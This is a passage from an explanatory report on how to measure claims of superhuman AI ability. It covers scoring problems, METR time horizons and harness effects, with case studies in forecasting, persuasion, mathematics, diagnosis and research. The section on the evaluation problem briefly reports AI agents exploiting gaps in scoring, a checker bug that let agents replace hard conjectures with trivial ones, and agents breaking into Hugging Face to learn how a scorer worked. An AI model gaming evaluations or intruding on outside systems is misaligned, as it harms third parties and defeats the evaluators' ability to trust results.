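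Chojecki also offers a proof that a system which improves itself fast enough will become superintelligent. The proof assumes that every margin below the threshold keeps growing at some minimum rate as the system uses more resources. This assumption rules out a plateau before the threshold, so the proof can't help decide whether there will be one.

### The evaluation problem

All these methods depend on someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of doing this beyond human level the evaluation problem. Researchers need frequent, precise scores that cover general ability and still work when no person could have produced the answer. Human graders are too slow to provide such scores, even where they can judge the work. The problem could slow the development of AI as well as the study of it, because developers rely on the same kinds of score to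 train their systems.

Automatic scores become less trustworthy when AI systems optimise hard for them. People who write a scoring program plan for the behaviour they expect. When the expected approaches fail, groups of AI agents with a lot of computing power start to try others, some of which exploit gaps in the scoring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents' main purpose seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

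Genewein and colleagues suggest two broad solutions. Researchers could generate tests automatically, for instance by having one system set problems for another. The setter doesn't always have to be the better solver, since it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. Or they could set open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, that require broad ability. Genewein and colleagues consider both approaches incomplete. Nobody knows how to combine a manageable number of automatic tests into a measure of general ability, and open-ended goals give results too rarely for quick or precise scoring.

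### Scoring answers that no human could produce

Measuring one capability at a time is easier because researchers can choose a method that suits each one. In a game, the rules determine who won, so nobody has to understand the winner's moves, and Elo ratings can rise well past the best human's. But a rating describes results against particular opponents. Suppose program A wins 70 percent of its games against B, B wins 70 percent against C, and C wins 70 percent against A. Each program averages 50 percent, so all three have the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts an even contest for every pair, even though one program in each pair wins 70 percent of the games.

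Head-to-head comparison also works for essays or legal advice, but a judge has to pick the winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that the order in which judges see two answers can affect their choice. They also advise against using a model to judge its own answers or those of closely related models, since it may favour them. An expert who can't follow either answer may choose the more persuasive one.

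Formal proof avoids human judgement in mathematics. A program checks every step, so people can accept a proof that is too long or strange for them to follow. But the program only checks that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. If that statement accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and the proof will be valid but worthless. The checker can also have bugs, such as one that let agents replace hard conjectures with trivial ones. A valid proof also doesn't show that the theorem was difficult.

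Open problems provide some evidence of difficulty because people have tried and failed to solve them. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried, and some problems remain open mainly because few people care about them. A solution may also turn up in a forgotten paper that was part of the training data. Reports of success can also mislead if they leave out the failures. A system that solves ten of the 1,000 open problems it attempts has achieved something no person had, but its success rate is 1 percent.

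Checking whether several answers are consistent can sometimes reveal mistakes even when researchers don't know the right answer. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that a law will pass and a 60 percent chance that it won't, the two figures add up to 120 percent instead of 100, so at least one must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. These consistency checks work however difficult the question is, but passing them proves little. A forecaster who knows nothing about the law can pass this one by answering 50 percent to both questions.

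Real-world outcomes are the most relevant test for many abilities. Engineers don't need to understand a new battery design to measure how long the battery lasts. But business and investment results mix skill with luck. If 1,000 people flip a coin each year to predict whether share prices will rise or fall, about one of them will be right ten years in a row. Outcomes also depend on money, equipment and human colleagues, so a successful drug may show what a whole company can do with an AI system rather than what the system can do alone. And outcomes can take years to arrive.

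### How METR's time horizon ran out

METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete, using the time that skilled people need as its unit. First it times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software. Then it tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and k = 1, a model would succeed at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Someone who needed it to be right four times in five could trust it only with tasks of up to 15 minutes.

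This kind of scale has no human maximum, so it can measure progress when tests with a fixed top score no longer can. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. But in May, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that were unreliable with its existing tasks.

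Measuring a long horizon requires long tasks. Suppose a model succeeds at 80 percent of 16-hour tasks and the collection contains nothing longer. Its horizon must be longer than 16 hours, but the estimate depends on k, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve gives 64 hours with k = 1 and 32 hours with k = 2. The estimate then depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's measured performance.

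METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks or months on each one. Even with unlimited money, nobody can time a person on a task that no person has completed, so human working time is a poor unit for the abilities that would most clearly be superhuman. The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks on 18 demands, including how long they would take a person, adds that length alone leaves out much of what makes a task difficult.

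### How the harness changes a score

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software around it that supplies tools and memory or lets it try again. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments where it must work out what to do. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI model at release scored about half a percent.

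*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, gives two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which does not favour any developer, and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. The second harness raised the score by using features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material it can take into account at one time.

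The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models. The 99.9 percent figure may be more informative for someone who wants to know what OpenAI's technology can do at its best. Burnell and colleagues would test a system as a whole, with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people use them together. They admit that the intelligence we attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if people became more intelligent when they picked up a calculator.

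Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a history test, its score shows how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues think researchers must decide which tools to allow for each test.

Neither of Astra's scores shows superhuman ability. People can solve every environment, so even a perfect score would show only that a system can do the same, and a much better system could not score any higher.

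### Do separate scores miss how abilities combine?

A system could do well on separate tests of memory, planning and reasoning and still fail at a job that requires all of them. Suppose a job needs four skills, and the system applies each one correctly in 90 percent of cases. If its failures are independent, it will complete about 66 percent of jobs. If all four skills fail on the same jobs, it will complete 90 percent, and if no two fail on the same job, it will complete 60 percent. The separate scores therefore give only a range for the combined success rate.

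Separate tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities one at a time so that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, but in practice it sometimes can. A model that can't store new memories might keep notes in a file and reread them later. If the notes are good, its score of zero for memory may matter little in a particular job.

The remedy is to test combinations of abilities too. Burnell and colleagues include problem solving and social cognition for this reason, and they insist that anyone planning to use a system for a particular job should also test it on the whole job. If the system fails, tests of single faculties help explain why. ADeLe instead predicts success from all 18 demands of a question at once. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks suggests that separate scores contain a good deal of information about combined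 performance, though most of those tasks were exam-style questions, not long projects.

Researchers can also measure complex capabilities one at a time. For example, they can treat running a clinical trial as a capability with its own tasks and human baseline. They could then compare a system's score on it with its scores for statistics and medical knowledge, to see whether the system was better at these component skills than at running a whole trial.

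### What a claim of superhuman ability should state

Carro and colleagues list what researchers should record about an evaluation, including the exact version of the system, its settings, and the tools and amount of computation available to it. A claim to have beaten humans needs the same details about the humans. The table lists seven things that any such claim should state, using an imaginary system that plans delivery routes as the example.

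| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The tasks and how researchers score them | Routes for one van with 200 stops, scored by total driving time |
| Baseline | Which people, how many, and whether they work alone or in teams | The median and the best of 50 experienced dispatchers, each working alone |
| Tools | What the system and the people may use, including the harness | Ordinary routing software for both |
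| Time | How long each side gets | Ten minutes per route |
| Cost | What each side costs, including failed attempts | $2 of computing per route, against $10 of a dispatcher's time |
| Reliability | How results vary between attempts, with a range of uncertainty | Average and worst of 20 attempts on each map |
| Fresh tasks | How researchers know the system has not seen the answers | 100 maps that an independent tester made after training ended |

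A test result can change dramatically depending on how reliable the system has to be. A system that succeeds 70 percent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight independent attempts, but it will succeed in all eight only 6 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success is the relevant figure if a verifier can pick out the successful attempt. The chance of succeeding every time matters more if every attempt has consequences, as when an agent handles real payments.

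Researchers should also find the best dispatcher with one set of maps and compare the system with that dispatcher on another set. If they use the same round of tests for both, the dispatcher's baseline score will probably include some luck.

A complete claim might read: "Version 2.1 planned routes with 6 percent less driving time than the best of 50 dispatchers (95 percent range: 4 to 8 percent), when both used ordinary routing software and had ten minutes for each of 100 new maps." Evaluators would report the costs and the worst attempts alongside it. Coping when a driver calls in sick is a different capability and would need its own test.

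## Five claims of superhuman ability examined

Few published claims of superhuman ability are this detailed. But in forecasting and persuasion, researchers can compare the results with an earlier prediction that AI would not get far ahead of people.

### Two predictions about the limits of AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think there are few real-world cognitive tasks on which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They name two tasks on which they believe human performance is already close to the limit. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

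Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They emphasise self-interest, and criticise an earlier study of AI persuasion in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim and others could give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so they doubt that such tests show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

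Both predictions are open to dispute because Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a number on "meaningfully." They also say they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.) If AI won only because it never got tired, they could treat the win as a refutation or as a minor exception. But they consider speed irrelevant in most areas.

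A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have already falsified or soon will. That judgement depends on whether the later results test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

### Forecasting

In February 2026, professional forecasters still made better predictions than AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026). The company projected that AI could pass its wider community of forecasters by April and the professionals by mid-2027. Its test asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training.

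On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth.

Start-ups build the best of these forecasters from ordinary language models. Some use several companies' models to investigate different parts of a question, gather data and debate the answer. Developers can also give a model only the information available before a past event, such as an election, check its forecast, change its instructions and try again. People can't train this way on events whose outcomes they remember.

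*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes AI's main advantage as the amount of research it can do. In half an hour, a model can do work that would take the forecaster a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster still thinks AI generally has worse judgement than people, but now believes judgement matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to.

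One tournament is weak evidence of the size of a lead, because luck affects who finishes first. Telling the Future compares these results to exhibition matches. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a better test. The institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. Parity here means the scores were statistically indistinguishable, which can happen even if one side is slightly better.

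Suppose an AI's Brier score is really 0.01 better than a superforecaster's, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. On 60 questions, Chojecki's formula gives a margin of about 0.5, well below the threshold of 2, which would take 900 questions to reach. Yet 0.01 could be a large part of the possible improvement if the best forecasters are already close to the lowest score that chance allows.

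These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who allowed for AI to match trained people. Neither result shows AI clearly ahead of an organised team with its own tools, and the Cup covered many kinds of events, while their prediction was about geopolitics. But we would also see parity if AI were on its way to surpassing human forecasters. The prediction will look much better if AI scores level off near those of the best people, and much worse if the gap keeps growing in AI's favour.

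Betting profits are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had gained 6 percent since June on $100,000 that it bet through its AI on the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. With so many traders, that 55,000-fold gain could owe a lot to luck, and it doesn't separate the AI's skill from that of the person who decided how much to bet.

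Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to the questions that governments and companies most want answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year before the article, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts still thought it was behind top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person. Such forecasts are also difficult to score, because nobody observes what would have happened if the other party had won.

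### Persuasion

The evidence that AI has beaten humans is much clearer for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

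The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much more AI changed them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary adults | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
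| 19 professional canvassers | The list of issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | A choice of issues and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had good reason to try hard, since the best persuader in the group would win £1,000 and everyone's bonus for each conversation depended on how they did relative to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who could match the AI systems. Among 275 people, the highest estimated effect was 9.9 points, while the AI systems averaged 13.9.

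Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points in the earlier experiment alone and 4.1 points after the coaching, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

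The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to their message length and speed. The two were then equally persuasive, with a 95 percent range for the difference of about 1.7 points either way. Before the limits, the AI had produced 294 words in under a second, while the debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about a minute and a half over each one.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more information into a conversation. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 at human speed. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, so the claims apparently didn't have to be true.

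This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters. But they were thinking of people with simple automated tools, and these persuaders had none. The persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Ready-made paragraphs might have helped them close some of the gap. The result also doesn't show that AI would win a spoken argument, where it couldn't deliver 300 words in a second.

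In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. Claude's increase was more than three times as large, though the difference was under 15 pence per person.

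These results don't test the prediction about self-interest. Changing an opinion about government policy requires no sacrifice, and a £1 donation is a smaller sacrifice than the £20 that Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed. A proper test would have to ask people to do something that clearly harmed them, which few ethics committees would allow. But the results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, because if world-champion debaters were already close to the limit of what persuasion can do, a machine shouldn't have beaten them so easily on ordinary political questions.

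AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and AI was ahead by only 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. All the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might do better against AI than a debater did.

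### Mathematics

When Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but the rise is too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

People already knew the answers to all these problems, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that AI can do mathematics that no person can. It might still show greater breadth than any individual has, because a mathematician who could solve one problem might be unable to solve another from a different field. Without scores for people who attempted the whole set, we can't say how large that advantage is.

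FrontierMath Erdős uses open problems instead. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 out of 68, or 3 percent. Those two solutions are better evidence of ability beyond existing human work than the far higher score on Tier 4, because nobody had solved the problems before.

OpenAI has released far more results of this kind. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dividing 372 by 4,000 suggests a success rate of about 9 percent, but this estimate is rough because a group can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant enough.

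The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science. They also include a solution to a problem about operator algebras from the 1940s, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said the release contained solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but it did not endorse the findings.

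Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, the day after releasing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half the results had come out without full verification. Even correct papers may be of little use if nobody can follow them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems in the collection and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

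Many of the manuscripts come with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. But a valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with its Lean code and found that the two didn't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

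Later in October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, OpenAI published the argument with a Lean proof, but the experts who agreed to study it, including two who had proposed the hypothesis, wrote that their involvement didn't certify the result. Another of the three concerned the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. OpenAI gave that 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but didn't publish it, so other researchers can't yet check it.

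The best-verified result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The conjecture is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published 17 million lines of Lean code that he had produced with the company's model Claude.

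The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Two further tools confirmed that it proved exactly the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics, and not an easier statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reports that the proof also covers some generalisations of the hypothesis.

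The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. According to unwire.hk, the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The listing reflects these rules and doesn't mean that anyone has found a mistake.

The proof shows that a mathematician working with Claude could do something no mathematician had done alone, but not what Claude could have done without him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's expertise played a major role in repeated attempts to get closer to the result, whereas OpenAI's October results mostly came from a simple prompt. Alpöge wrote that Claude was far ahead of him near the end. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also admitted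 that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

AI remains weak at writing for human readers. Attempts to have Claude write a readable version produced more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code and a four-page note. A mathematician who wanted to use the new ideas elsewhere would first have to extract them. These successes also don't measure how well AI chooses questions worth asking, because people chose the famous ones long ago.

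### Medical diagnosis

In June 2025, Microsoft announced what it called "The Path to Medical Superintelligence". The research behind it, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system gets a short description of a patient and can then ask questions and order medical tests before giving a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case reveals each finding only on request. Every medical test has a price, so the researchers could compare costs as well as accuracy.

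Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps a list of likely diagnoses, while another looks for evidence against the leading one. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, the system was right in 80 percent of cases and spent about 20 percent less on tests than human doctors. A more expensive setting raised its accuracy to 85.5 percent. Twenty-one practising doctors from the UK and the United States had an average accuracy of 20 percent.

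A lead of at least 60 percentage points is very large, but the baseline was weak. The doctors were generalists, who would normally send many such patients to a specialist. They also had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, all of which Microsoft acknowledged doctors may normally use. Difficult cases are usually solved by a hospital team, and a generalist working alone from memory is a poor substitute for one.

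The test also contains no healthy patients and few ordinary complaints, because the journal chooses cases that are puzzling. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and an AI system always detects it but also suspects it in 2 percent of other patients. The system would raise about 20 false alarms for each real case. A test that includes only patients with unusual illnesses can't reveal this problem.

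Later research has looked at whether AI helps the people who use it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. This evidence comes from real patients, but the study compared clinicians with and without AI. It doesn't show that the AI is a better clinician overall, because a tool can catch some of a clinician's mistakes without being one.

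Members of the public may not benefit in the same way. In a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of written scenarios. People using the same models identified one in less than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group that used other methods. The models included GPT-4o, so newer ones may be better at getting the necessary information from a patient. A claim of medical superintelligence would need a comparison between an AI system working alone and specialists with their usual resources, which neither study made.

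### Open-ended research

AI agents have beaten expert humans at some narrow research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. A program can score these tasks, so an agent can try thousands of variations and keep what works. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Such results have encouraged forecasts that AI will soon take over AI research.

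Open-ended research has no automatic score. Someone has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle the question and when to start again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model has learned from. The answers weren't yet online, so the agents couldn't look them up.

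For each question, the researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, full internet access, computing power for experiments and a further $3,000 to spend on the model. One author from each original paper then graded the agents' work as a conference reviewer would, from 1 to 6. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers' colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

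But the agents then tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them when the results were disappointing. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard.

Feedback from an AI reviewer didn't solve this. The reviewer rejected draft after draft, often for the same reasons that the human experts later gave, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI able to recognise good research could be used to train agents to produce it, as happens with mathematics problems. But the AI reviewer saw only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

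The study had only two research questions. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are known for their sceptical view of AI, co-wrote the study and helped to design it. The team published the reviews so that others could judge for themselves, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

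A more basic problem is that no human took the same test. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, while the agents had six days. A good researcher might also have failed to write an acceptable paper in that time. The agents' unspent budgets suggest that more time alone wouldn't have been enough, but we can't tell from the study whether they did better or worse than a person would have under the same conditions.

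The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a few months later and is a far greater research achievement than either of these papers would have been. It doesn't contradict the study, because its goal was fixed in advance and a computer could check whether the proof had reached it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, which would show whether agents are also improving at research whose goal can't be stated so exactly.

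| Domain | Human baseline | Size of AI's lead | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, and skilled forecasters on ForecastBench | First, second and fifth place in one Cup, but no clear lead on ForecastBench | No clear win over organised teams on geopolitical questions |
| Persuasion | Elite debaters after coaching, and professional canvassers | 4.1 points out of 100 over the debaters, and about 15 pence of a £1 bonus over the canvassers | No test of persuading people to act against their own interests, or of spoken persuasion |
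| Mathematics | Everyone who had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis | A proof that nobody had found before, which has no natural score | Unclear how much depended on the mathematician who worked with the AI |
| Medical diagnosis | 21 generalist doctors without books, colleagues or AI | 60 to 65.5 percentage points | No comparison with specialists who have their usual resources and see real patients |
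| Open-ended research | None under the same conditions | No lead shown, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 | Only two research questions, and no person who had the same six days |
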